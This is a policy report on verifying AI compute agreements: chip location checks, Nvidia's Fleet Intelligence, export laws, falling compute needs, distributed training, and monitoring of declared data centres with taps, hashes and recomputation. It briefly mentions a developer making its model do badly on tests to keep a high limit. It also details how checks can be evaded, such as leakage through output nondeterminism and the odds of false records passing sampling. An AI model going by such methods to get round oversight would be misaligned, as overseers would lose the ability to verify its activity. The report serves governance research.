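*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test on a rented AI chip. The test measured delays between the chip and 169 measuring points, or landmarks, and compared them with the chip's true location and 11 false ones around the world. The delays were consistent with the true location and ruled out nine of the false ones, but two remained possible. One landmark also gave a physically impossible result, apparently because its operator had registered it in the wrong place. The other measurements exposed the error, but it shows that a verifier has to check its landmarks as well as the chips. Avellar and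 Grunewald warn that an attacker who took control of landmarks could falsify the timings directly.

These tests suggest that the method can usually distinguish between distant countries when nobody is trying to fake a chip's location. No one has published a measurement of how often it would detect an attempt by a capable government.

### What Nvidia has deployed

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for data centres, is the closest thing to a working system. Nvidia introduced it in late 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. A small program that customers install on their servers sends data on the chips' temperature, power use, workload and faults to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia says the service also uses attestation to check daily that the chips are genuine and that nobody has tampered with their configuration.

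It is less clear how the service establishes where a chip is. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reports that Nvidia's software measures delays to the company's servers and can indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia's technical description doesn't mention delays. It says customers can view their chips by "compute zone", a group of machines enrolled at the same site. If the location comes from enrolment, it is only the customer's declaration, which a verifier would still have to check.

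In November 2026, Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol in Fleet Intelligence if they wanted to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November it announced a broader requirement for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. They will have to use Fleet Intelligence so that Nvidia can verify the identity and location of their chips during BIS's export-control inspections. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery. It hasn't disclosed any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia has given no start date and hasn't explained how it will check locations in an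 audit.

Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 chips. That is roughly half a per cent of the 20.2 million AI chips counted in *How to Catch a GPU*.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some form of checking for exported chips. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion.

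The Chip Security Act, known as a chip-tracking bill, may not lead to delay-based checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a clause that also accepts "periodic on-site audits or inventories", and the Commerce Department would choose among the options. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners could prepare for audits unless inspectors come at random or with very little notice. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the bill doesn't require companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown, and that the commerce secretary could waive some requirements to protect American competitiveness.

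The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could implement the requirements. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm his account. Nvidia's announcement about neoclouds two and a half weeks later makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for customers who cooperate.

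As of 4 December 2026, the bill was not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

### A chip in the right country can serve the wrong user

A chip in Malaysia could pass every location check while a company in Beijing rents it. The Commerce Department's November rule on remote access covers this case using customer records rather than a signal from the chip.

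The threshold of about 750 H100s applies to the total across "linked" data centres that share work, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so a provider can't avoid it by splitting a customer's chips between sites. The rule can also apply to chips already installed in a foreign data centre if the operator later rents them to a restricted company. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that providers already above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, or until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Some uses are exempt, including the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, according to The Vanguard USA.

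The rule's legal basis may be weak. According to WilmerHale, BIS had previously supported a separate bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. The AI Overwatch Act, which congressional leaders agreed to put in the same defence bill as the Chip Security Act, contains provisions on remote access. If that act passes, a legal challenge would probably be less of a threat.

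### When a chip stops answering

A smuggler has little reason to let a diverted chip answer a location check, because a prompt reply to a nearby landmark server would show that the chip had left the permitted country. A verifier should therefore expect a smuggled chip not to respond. But a chip also stops responding when an honest owner unplugs its server, so the verifier needs other evidence to distinguish the two cases.

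| Possible reason | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Switched off | The chip answers when the verifier asks the owner to turn it on |
| In transit | Carrier and customs records match, and the chip answers from its new site by an agreed date |
| Broken | The chip has a history of faults, and the owner can hand it over |
| Disconnected | Neighbouring chips fell silent at the same moment, the network operator confirms a fault, or the site is still using power |
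| Diverted | The owner can't produce the chip, or produces a replica |

A verifier can use failure rates to estimate roughly how many chips will break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, an owner of 2,000 chips would replace nine a year. If 1,000 of those chips stopped reporting overnight, the verifier could largely rule out individual breakdowns as the cause. It would still have to consider whether there had been a power cut or a network fault, or whether someone had moved the chips.

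Slow losses are harder to judge. Suppose the owner reported 14 broken chips in a year instead of the expected nine. If failures happen independently, an honest owner would have 14 or more in about 7 per cent of years. If 50 owners of the same size each reported 14, the total of 700 would be far above the expected 450, but the verifier wouldn't know which owners were lying. The study is also small, with about five replacements a year, and other data centres may run their chips harder.

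The verifier can ask to see the missing chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest randomly asking owners to send particular chips to an American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline makes it difficult to bring a chip back from another country in time. This check works less well for a chip that the owner says is dead. A dead chip can't sign anything, so staff would have to rely on its serial number, which smugglers can fake, as they allegedly did in the Supermicro case. Examining the silicon might help, though few embassies could do this.

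Fleet Intelligence could provide a history of a chip's faults. If a chip had weeks of memory errors before it went silent, a breakdown would be a more plausible explanation. But the monitoring program runs on the owner's machines, so a dishonest owner might be able to falsify some of the data.

Avellar and Grunewald point out that chips can't reply while they are being shipped or stored, so the method would also miss a diversion before a chip's first reply. Nobody would have expected a reply from the Supermicro servers, for example, because they were supposedly in storage. A verifier could set a deadline for every exported chip's first reply, or have inspectors switch on a sample in the warehouse.

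How soon the verifier should investigate chips that stop reporting depends on the violation it is trying to catch. If it waits a month, the 29-day training run from the earlier example will already be over. If it investigates after an hour, it will spend most of its time looking into routine maintenance. It could act sooner when large groups of chips stop reporting together, and give single chips more time.

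Jacobs notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Fleet Intelligence can't disable a chip. A chip that doesn't report keeps working unless it depends on something like a licence that expires if it isn't renewed.

### Tracking or a backdoor?

In 2025, Chinese authorities raised questions about the security of Nvidia's chips, and the Chip Security Act appears to have added to their concerns. According to Transformer, Nvidia replied that its chips contain no "kill switches" or backdoors, and that building them in would be a bad idea. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to get into a system, and a kill switch would let the outsider turn the system off.

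Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that a delay-based location check would reveal nothing about what a customer was computing, or even exactly where the chip was. Some American critics still compare such proposals with the Clipper Chip, a government plan from the 1990s that would have given officials access to encrypted communications.

Burga's defence applies better to a simple timing check than to Fleet Intelligence, which also collects data on workload and power use. Nvidia has published the code of its monitoring program so that customers can see what it sends. That should reassure some of them, but it doesn't let them inspect the rest of the chip.

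Chinese officials also have some reason to worry that a future software update could add "region locking" to chips that report their location. Region locking, which IAPS's 2024 report discusses, would disable or slow a chip whose location nobody could verify. Nvidia's promise about its current chips can't rule out such an update, especially since American law could change.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a device that would time its own messages to a landmark, possibly without identifying itself, and then prove only that it was in a permitted area. This would protect the owner's privacy, but it wouldn't rule out a kill switch elsewhere in the chip.

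### Chips outside the system

Fleet Intelligence works with Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, but it offers attestation, its strongest feature, only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It therefore couldn't attest many of the chips already smuggled into China, even if someone there agreed to install it. The H100 prototype suggests that this restriction is partly a software choice rather than a physical limit.

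Voluntary enrolment also tends to miss smuggled chips, because companies with nothing to hide are the most likely to join and, as Jacobs notes, anyone else can decline. Finding all 100,000 enrolled chips where they should be would therefore reveal very little about smuggling. Nvidia also doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer who enrols, according to Tom's Hardware.

A legal requirement for exports would help with the selection problem, but most chips never leave the United States. If sales follow the pattern Epoch AI found, a rule covering only exports would reach at most 28 per cent of new computing power, and less once Chinese-made chips are left out. That may be enough for export control, but an agreement between rivals would also have to cover American chips in American data centres, and China would presumably want landmarks that Washington didn't control.

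Buyers can also avoid the feature by choosing other chips. Nvidia's software doesn't cover Google's or Huawei's chips, and Transformer reports a concern that compulsory tracking could push foreign customers towards Huawei. A verifier would then lose the records of foreign sales as well as the location signal. In September 2025, when Transformer published its article, Huawei was far behind in quality and scale, so most buyers had a strong reason to accept tracking. That reason will weaken if Chinese chips improve.

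Tracking could also attract some buyers. AI Frontiers suggests that location checks might make American officials more willing to approve sales to countries with a high risk of smuggling. Without tracking, a customer in Malaysia may be unable to buy Nvidia chips at all.

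## Training that needs less compute and fewer large sites

More efficient training can weaken a limit on compute even if satellites, registers and location checks all work as well as ever. Suppose a rule bans training runs of 10^26 FLOP or more because of what a model of that size can do. Once developers can get the same abilities from 10^25 FLOP, they can build the model without breaking the rule. If negotiators then lower the limit to 10^25, a government that wants to train the model in secret needs only a tenth of the chips it would have needed before.

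The cause is progress in algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Researchers usually express this progress as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls each year. If the factor is g, then after t years

FLOP needed = original FLOP ÷ g^t.

Estimates of g differ enormously, partly because they measure different things.

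### From 3 times a year to 60

The most widely used estimate of algorithmic progress is about 3 times a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023. The study starts from a scaling law, an equation that predicts how well a model will guess the next fragment of text from the model's size and the amount of training data. It treats each year of progress as equivalent to having a larger model and more data, then finds the yearly growth that best fits the models' measured performance. The estimate covers pre-training, the first and traditionally largest phase of training, but not post-training, in which developers refine the pre-trained model.

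*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists two similar figures for the yearly rate of algorithmic progress. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that it was about 4x, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3x after adjusting for falling hardware prices. Their agreement offers limited reassurance, because Amodei's figure is a guess and the other starts from prices instead of training records.

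Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got about 6 times a year by measuring what models can do. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b,

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, which gave an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly factor is therefore e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

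Ho and colleagues' range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Most of this uncertainty comes from k, which they could estimate from only three families of four models each. The LLaMA 2 family implies a factor of 4 and the LLaMA 3.1 family a factor of 20. They distrust the factor of 20 but found no strong reason to exclude it. They also had too little data to test whether efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large runs. This matters a good deal for a rule that applies only to large runs.

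The highest estimate comes from a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. For each level, the researcher drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that set a new record for reaching it with the least compute. The median line gives a 16-fold fall per year, and an average weighted by the researcher's own judgement gives about 60-fold. The researcher expects a fall of about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

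The difference arises partly because this method includes post-training and follows the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones. When Ho and colleagues also followed the models with the best methods, their central estimate rose from 6 to 9. A reader commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thinks 60 is too high, partly because newer developers may tune their models to the benchmarks and test questions leak into training data over time. Catching up can also take less compute because the first developer has already done some of the work. A small model trained on a large model's answers benefits from compute that isn't counted in its own total.

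Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the improvement may come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

The estimates of 3 and 6 are more relevant to a rule meant to stop anyone from building a more capable system than exists today, while the catch-up estimates apply to a rule meant to stop others from copying an existing system.

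### A limit of 10^26 FLOP after two years

The table shows how much compute a developer would need two years later to train a model that originally took 10^26 FLOP. The last column gives the number of chips that could finish the run in 29 days, compared with 100,000 H100e originally.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after two years | Chips for a 29-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 11,000 H100e |
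| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 2,800 H100e |
| 16 times (catch-up) | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 390 H100e |
| 60 times (catch-up) | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 28 H100e |

The catch-up rows are a warning rather than a forecast, because they apply a rate measured over a short period, mostly on much smaller models. But even if the compute needed for a given model fell only threefold a year, the negotiators would have to cut the limit to a ninth after two years to keep blocking that model. If they left the limit at 10^26 FLOP, a developer could stay just under it and train a model that would have taken 9 × 10^26 FLOP when they signed. If the compute needed fell sixfold a year, that figure would be 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

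Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods raise capability by about 0.3 units a year on their scale, with no extra compute. The first GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so developers under a fixed compute limit could make an improvement of that size in about three and a half years. Across the estimate's range of 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, it would take roughly two to ten years.

Progress also comes in jumps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A regime would get little warning of another such invention.

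### Spreading a run over several sites

Developers have traditionally trained large models in one place because the chips must keep exchanging results. The simplest way to split training across sites is to give each site a full copy of the model and different data. After every step, the sites share the changes they have calculated for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), average them and continue from the same point.

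For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange between sites is 200 gigabytes, which would take 64 seconds over a link of 25 gigabits a second. If each step takes ten seconds of computing and the sites exchange results after every step, the chips would be idle for most of the run. If the sites instead work separately for 500 steps between exchanges, the waiting falls to about 1 per cent of the time. However, the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which can make the training less effective.

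In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind tested this approach, which they called DiLoCo, on small language models. With eight groups of chips, DiLoCo did about as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of it to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion fragments of text. The run used chips on three continents, with at most 112 H100s at once. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per fragment, this took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1,700 times less than the 10^26 FLOP in the example.

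Much larger runs have also used several sites. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its most capable model, in multiple data centres joined by its own fast network. A secret project would struggle to copy that arrangement because it used large buildings and a private network. INTELLECT-1 is closer to what a violator would want, but it was small and nobody was trying to hide it. Neither run shows whether a government could secretly train a leading model across dozens of ordinary buildings.

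Splitting a training run across sites weakens searches for buildings more than it weakens other checks. If 100,000 H100s were spread evenly over ten sites, each site would draw 13 megawatts, compared with 130 for a single site. The run would still use 100,000 chips, or slightly more if the slower links between sites left chips idle some of the time, so a chip balance would show at least as many missing.

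More sites also give inspectors more chances to find one. If they had a 10 per cent chance of finding each of the ten sites in a year, independently, they would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one, and they might be able to use its records to find the others. The violator gains from splitting the work between sites only if each small site is much harder to find than the large one would have been.

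Better algorithms are a problem for both methods because they reduce both the number of chips and the size of the buildings a project needs. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that gains from hardware and algorithms multiply. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year and chips did 1.6 times as much work per watt, a project that needed 130 megawatts would need under 6 after two years. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, it would need about 1.4. The chip balance would have to be accurate enough to reveal a gap 9 times smaller in the first case and 36 times smaller in the second.

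### How far could a small hidden project get?

A verifier could accept some missing chips if nobody could do much with them. The AI Futures Project takes roughly this view in Plan A. Researchers need compute to test ideas as well as to train models, so the group expects the scenario's covert project, which has 500,000 H100e, to progress slowly compared with AI research elsewhere, which uses roughly 100 million H100e.

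The number of hidden chips is uncertain. *Additional research for Plan A* discusses a median estimate of 1.5 million H100e for a Chinese diversion effort that starts a year before the deal, before accounting for the chance of detection. According to the post, team members had different intuitions about covert projects, and substantial uncertainty remains.

Critics worry more about methods than about chips. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that if researchers can communicate freely, they will probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another asks what would stop a covert project from rediscovering methods that everyone else had agreed not to use.

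The AI Futures Project replies that algorithms spread to covert projects but compute doesn't. Plan A therefore lets the world's legal compute grow while regulators hold back algorithmic improvements. This answers part of the criticism but makes the plan depend on the regulators. Plan A also requires companies to publish their research, partly to make discoveries less profitable, but a covert project could read it too. According to another commenter, one of the plan's authors conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

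How soon a covert project could train a dangerous system depends heavily on how fast training methods improve. With 500,000 H100e running at 40 per cent of peak speed, the project could perform about 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. Suppose a dangerous system would take 10^30 FLOP with today's methods, a figure chosen only for illustration. To train it in a year, the project would need methods about 160 times more efficient. It would have them after 4.6 years if efficiency improved 3 times a year, after 2.8 years at 6 times a year, and after 12.5 years if regulators held progress to 1.5 times a year.

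At that slower pace, tripling the project's chips to 1.5 million would save it 2.7 years, while one leaked invention as valuable as the transformer would save it nearly five years. On these assumptions, a verifier that could prevent only one of the two, the diversion of the extra chips or the leak, should prevent the leak.

The dispute is largely about whether small projects can find and use the important improvements. One defender of Plan A says that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, meaning the gains appear mainly in large runs. Researchers could test this by training models with and without each major improvement at, say, 10^21, 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. If the gains were much larger in the largest runs, a project with few chips would benefit less from a leak. If they were equally large in the smallest runs, the critics would have a much stronger case.

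It would also help to know how long outsiders take to reproduce a company's unpublished methods, and how many past improvements came from groups with less than 1 per cent of the leaders' compute. The catch-up estimates suggest that imitation is fast, but they don't separate copying from independent discovery. If Epoch AI is right that better data explain most of the gains, datasets may be what needs protecting, and a spy could carry those away on a disk.

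### Keeping the limit useful

The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold on a schedule, for instance to a third of its level every year, so that each reduction doesn't require a new negotiation. But an error in the assumed rate compounds. After three years, the limit would be eight times too high if efficiency had improved sixfold each year, or 27 times lower than necessary if efficiency had stopped improving, in which case it would cover harmless work. A lower limit also means more sites to inspect. After four years, a limit that started at 10^26 FLOP would be about 1.2 × 10^24, less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

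Governments could instead adjust the limit when tests show that models of a given size have become more capable. They would not have to guess the rate of improvement in advance, but they could test a model only after someone had trained it, and a developer that wanted a high limit could make its model do badly on the tests. Tests of declared models also can't reveal a method used only in a secret project.

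Simulations by Ho and colleagues suggest how fast such a system could react. Under moderate noise, their method detected a doubling in the pace of AI progress within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration 38 per cent of the time, on average, when there had been none. With that rate of false alarms, a detection would justify more tests, but a government would be unlikely to close laboratories because of it.

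A cap on the total number of chips would slow the decay rather than adjust to it. If the world's stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, as assumed earlier, and efficiency improved 3-fold, effective training compute would grow 7.5-fold a year. Freezing the stock would reduce that growth to 3-fold a year. One commenter on Plan A thinks heavy limits on compute could gain 15 to 30 years even if algorithms kept improving. Another prefers such limits because chips and factories are physical objects that governments know how to control.

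A cap would burden everyone who uses AI, since the same chips run chatbots, medical tools and research. It would also make hidden chips more valuable. The AI Futures Project makes this objection to a more drastic proposal, in which governments would dismantle the chip industry and need perhaps 10 to 20 years to rebuild it. Under Plan A, 100,000 hidden chips would give their owner little advantage, but they might give a large one in a world that had stopped making chips. The proposal's defender replies that most chips would break within about five years. The low failure rate at the American supercomputing centre mentioned earlier gives this claim little support, though older chips may fail faster.

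MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research on more efficient training, training across unmonitored sites and better AI chips, to prevent or slow these advances. MIRI estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for officials to interview many of them and track where they work. It concedes that a few people with ordinary computers might escape notice.

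This is probably the most controversial remedy, because it would limit what scientists can study and publish. The closest precedent is the automatic secrecy of nuclear weapons information, and American courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. The AI Futures Project worries that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. Regulators might struggle to tell a harmless paper about training data from one that conceals a major gain. A critic of Plan A doubts that they could slow progress by more than half.

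Even halving the speed would make a large difference over time. If the compute needed for a given model falls by a factor of 3 every year, it falls by a factor of 59,000 in ten years. If it falls by a factor of 3 every two years, the ten-year factor is 243. Negotiators would still have to lower the threshold, but they would have far longer to do it. A limit meant to last for decades needs a remedy that slows the fall in the compute needed, because a schedule or a testing programme would eventually lower the limit to the level of ordinary computers.

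### The limits in MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's draft, published in November 2025, combines all of these remedies except a fixed schedule. It has three thresholds for training and one for groups of chips.

| What the limit covers | Level | Consequence above it |
|---|---|---|
| New training runs | 10^22 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run |
| Further training of existing models | 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
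| New training runs | 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Connected or co-located chips | 16 H100e | The owner must keep them in a declared, monitored facility |

MIRI would have preferred to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. MIRI set the compute limit at 10^24 FLOP to leave a margin for better algorithms. It added a separate limit for existing models because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 and released many of them publicly. Governments can't recall the released models, but they can try to prevent large modifications to them.

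The chip limit is meant to make illegal training impractically slow outside monitored sites. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At that speed, they would take 73 days to reach 10^23 FLOP, the limit on further training of an existing model. An owner could therefore break that limit without having enough chips to require monitoring.

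Several small groups of chips could also train a model together. Twenty-four groups of 16 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month if they lost no time to communication. The draft counts chips as one group if they are networked to perform a task together, and it limits each group's memory to make distributed training harder. But inspectors would first have to discover that the groups were connected.

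If the research restrictions failed and training efficiency tripled each year, a single group of 16 H100e could match the original two-year run in eight months after one year of progress, and in 80 days after two. To preserve the two-year margin, the treaty would by then have to lower the chip limit from 16 H100e to fewer than two. If efficiency instead grew sixfold each year, the limit would have to be less than half an H100e. MIRI itself says that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if efficiency kept improving, and that monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if it were possible.

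Under the draft treaty, a technical body would test models trained within the limits and propose new thresholds, which the United States or China could veto. All parties would also meet every three years to review the treaty. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 3 each year, a limit left unchanged between reviews could be 27 times too high by the next one, or 216 times if it fell by a factor of 6. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately change the training thresholds, the chip limit or the boundaries of restricted research.

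An emergency change would expire after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it by consensus. MIRI argues that requiring consensus protects the treaty from pressure to weaken it. But if a new algorithm made the old limit unsafe, either government could restore that limit after 30 days by withholding its approval.

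## Checking what declared data centres compute

A verifier may know exactly how many chips a declared data centre holds but not whether they are running existing models for customers or training a forbidden one. No government would let a rival check by reading the owner's code, models and customer data.

The simplest rule to check is that declared chips may run approved models (inference) but may not train new ones. A verifier only has to slow training at these sites enough that a violator would do better with hidden chips. If 1.5 per cent of the world's chips are hidden, as Plan A assumes, slowing illegal training on the declared chips by a factor of more than about 65 gains little. If only 0.1 per cent are hidden, a factor of 1,000 is worth aiming for.

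The H100 already counts its operations and supports attestation, so one shortcut would be to have chips report their own work. But attestation is vulnerable to physical attack, as it is in location checks. Ansari (2026) writes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that it also doesn't yet cover jobs that use many chips at once.

A rival government would also have to trust the manufacturer. In the MIRI working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya points out that nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. The draft therefore proposes placing the monitoring equipment around the AI chips, with each side relying only on processors it supplied itself.

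### Inspectors, cameras and meters

Besides checking the chip inventory, inspectors at a declared site can make sure that data has no way around the monitoring equipment, which is their main job in Cankaya's design. Cameras or guards watch who enters and which machines they touch, while sensors detect radio or sound signals that could carry data out of the building. Inspectors also take randomly chosen optical parts to a laboratory, but they don't have to examine the inside of an AI chip.

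Physical inspections expose the site's layout and bring foreigners close to valuable equipment. To make spying harder, Cankaya suggests teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, and its main cost is labour. The strictest version, which combines short-notice visits with continuous monitoring and destructive tests on sample hardware, isn't yet feasible.

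Nobody can tell what a rack is computing by looking at it, but power and network meters help a little. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from such measurements, though the computers' owners weren't trying to hide anything. Researchers haven't systematically tested such software against disguised work, and no published study gives a false-alarm rate for power readings. Owners also have some control over the readings, as in an informal experiment where the power graph of a real training run traced the outline of a reclining man.

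### Recording the traffic

Chips have to receive data and send out results, so a verifier can use network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable, to record everything that crosses the data centre's boundary. Stock exchanges and telecommunications companies already use taps.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a tap that computes a hash of the traffic, a short string that serves as a fingerprint of the data. The verifier receives only the hashes and the owner keeps the data, because passing the traffic itself to a rival would be unacceptable. Anyone with the data can recompute the hash, but nobody can recover the data from the hash. If the owner later produces a false record, it won't match the hash.

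The owner needs proof that the tap sends out nothing else. A glass splitter, which has no electronics to tamper with, gives the owner a copy of everything the tap sends, which the owner can check by recomputing the hashes. The equipment also evens out the timing of messages, because timing could carry a hidden signal.

Hashes can still reveal secrets if each one covers too little data. If a chatbot sends its answer one fragment of text at a time, there are only about 200,000 possible fragments, so the verifier could hash all of them in advance and look up the answer. Cankaya and colleagues recommend sending at least ten fragments together, or computing one hash for about 100 messages, so there are too many combinations to try.

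They estimate the storage cost for 100,000 chips that each generate 2,000 fragments a second. With about 200 bytes of formatting around each fragment, a year's records come to 1.26 million terabytes. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre. This storage estimate is deliberately high, but it leaves out the cost of the taps, guards and inspectors.

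No one has yet built and tested the complete device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

Traffic records also don't directly show what happens inside the boundary. An owner could secretly train a model there, and the tap would only make it harder to get the model out. At present, some data could still get past the tap, because answers from the same model can vary slightly for technical reasons. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this variation could hide about 0.1 bits of data per fragment. Across 200,000 busy chips, that adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the answers exactly repeatable would fix this, and the next method also requires it.

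### Recomputing a random sample

Once the verifier has the hashes, it can pick some at random and ask the owner to account for them. In Cankaya's draft, a check has five steps:

1. The owner supplies the data behind the chosen hashes and says which model, software and settings produced them.
2. Isolated computers inside the data centre confirm that the data match the hashes.
3. The computers repeat the calculation and compare the result with the recorded output.
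4. They check whether the rules allow this model and this use.
5. They release a minimal verdict. If something is wrong, it identifies only the suspicious hashes.

The isolated computers form three groups, one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They release a verdict only if all three groups agree. The installation might fit in three racks.

If the agreement has a list of approved models and software, the computers can check whether a model is on it. Without such a list, somebody has to decide whether an unfamiliar program is training a model, and the program's author may have written it to be hard to understand.

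Repeating a calculation exactly is hard because chips round off long sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits and eventually the text a model produces. To make exact repetition possible, the owner has to record the type of chip, how the chips divided the work and how many requests they processed together. Exact repeatability may not slow the chips much. Cankaya and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reports minimal loss of speed in a large commercial model. The American company Thinking Machines reports a loss of about 5 per cent.

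Some mismatches will come from innocent faults, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory. The checks won't deter cheating if an owner can blame every mismatch on a fault, but the agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every fault as cheating. Cankaya wants the two sides to measure the normal error rate in advance and agree on how to investigate a mismatch, but leaves that procedure for others to design.

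Recomputation puts the owner's secrets at more risk than the other methods do, because computers that the verifier trusts handle the owner's models and customers' messages. If shielding limited any secret transmission to one kilobit a second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but sending a page describing a new training method would take less than 20 seconds. The draft therefore allows practically no leakage from these computers.

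A newer proposal would let the owner's own computers repeat the work and would show the verifier only how much data and computation each answer required. Repeating an ordinary answer takes the approved model and at most a few megabytes of text. One of the proposal's developers estimates that repeating a single training step for a very large model would also take 10 to 20 terabytes of intermediate values, millions of times more data than the text. Independent researchers have not yet established whether an owner could evade this check by dividing the training into small enough pieces.

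### How many false records can pass?

Suppose a data centre produces three million records a day and the verifier recomputes one in 1,000. The verifier chooses them at random after receiving all the hashes, so the owner can't know in advance which records will be checked. The verifier has a 0.1 per cent chance of checking any particular false record, so the owner can expect to submit about 1,000 false records before one is caught. If the owner submits k false records, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999^k.

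| False records in a day | Share of all records | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.003% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.03% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.33% | 99.995% |

The harm that 1,000 false records could do depends on how much computation each one covers. A 1,000-token answer from a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. A thousand such answers take about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, or one 500-millionth of the forbidden 10^26 FLOP run.

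But if each record covers an hour's work by 100,000 H100e, the 29-day run produces only about 700 records. A verifier that checked one record in 1,000 would miss the run about half the time. Light sampling is therefore safe only if the agreement limits how much computation a single record can cover.

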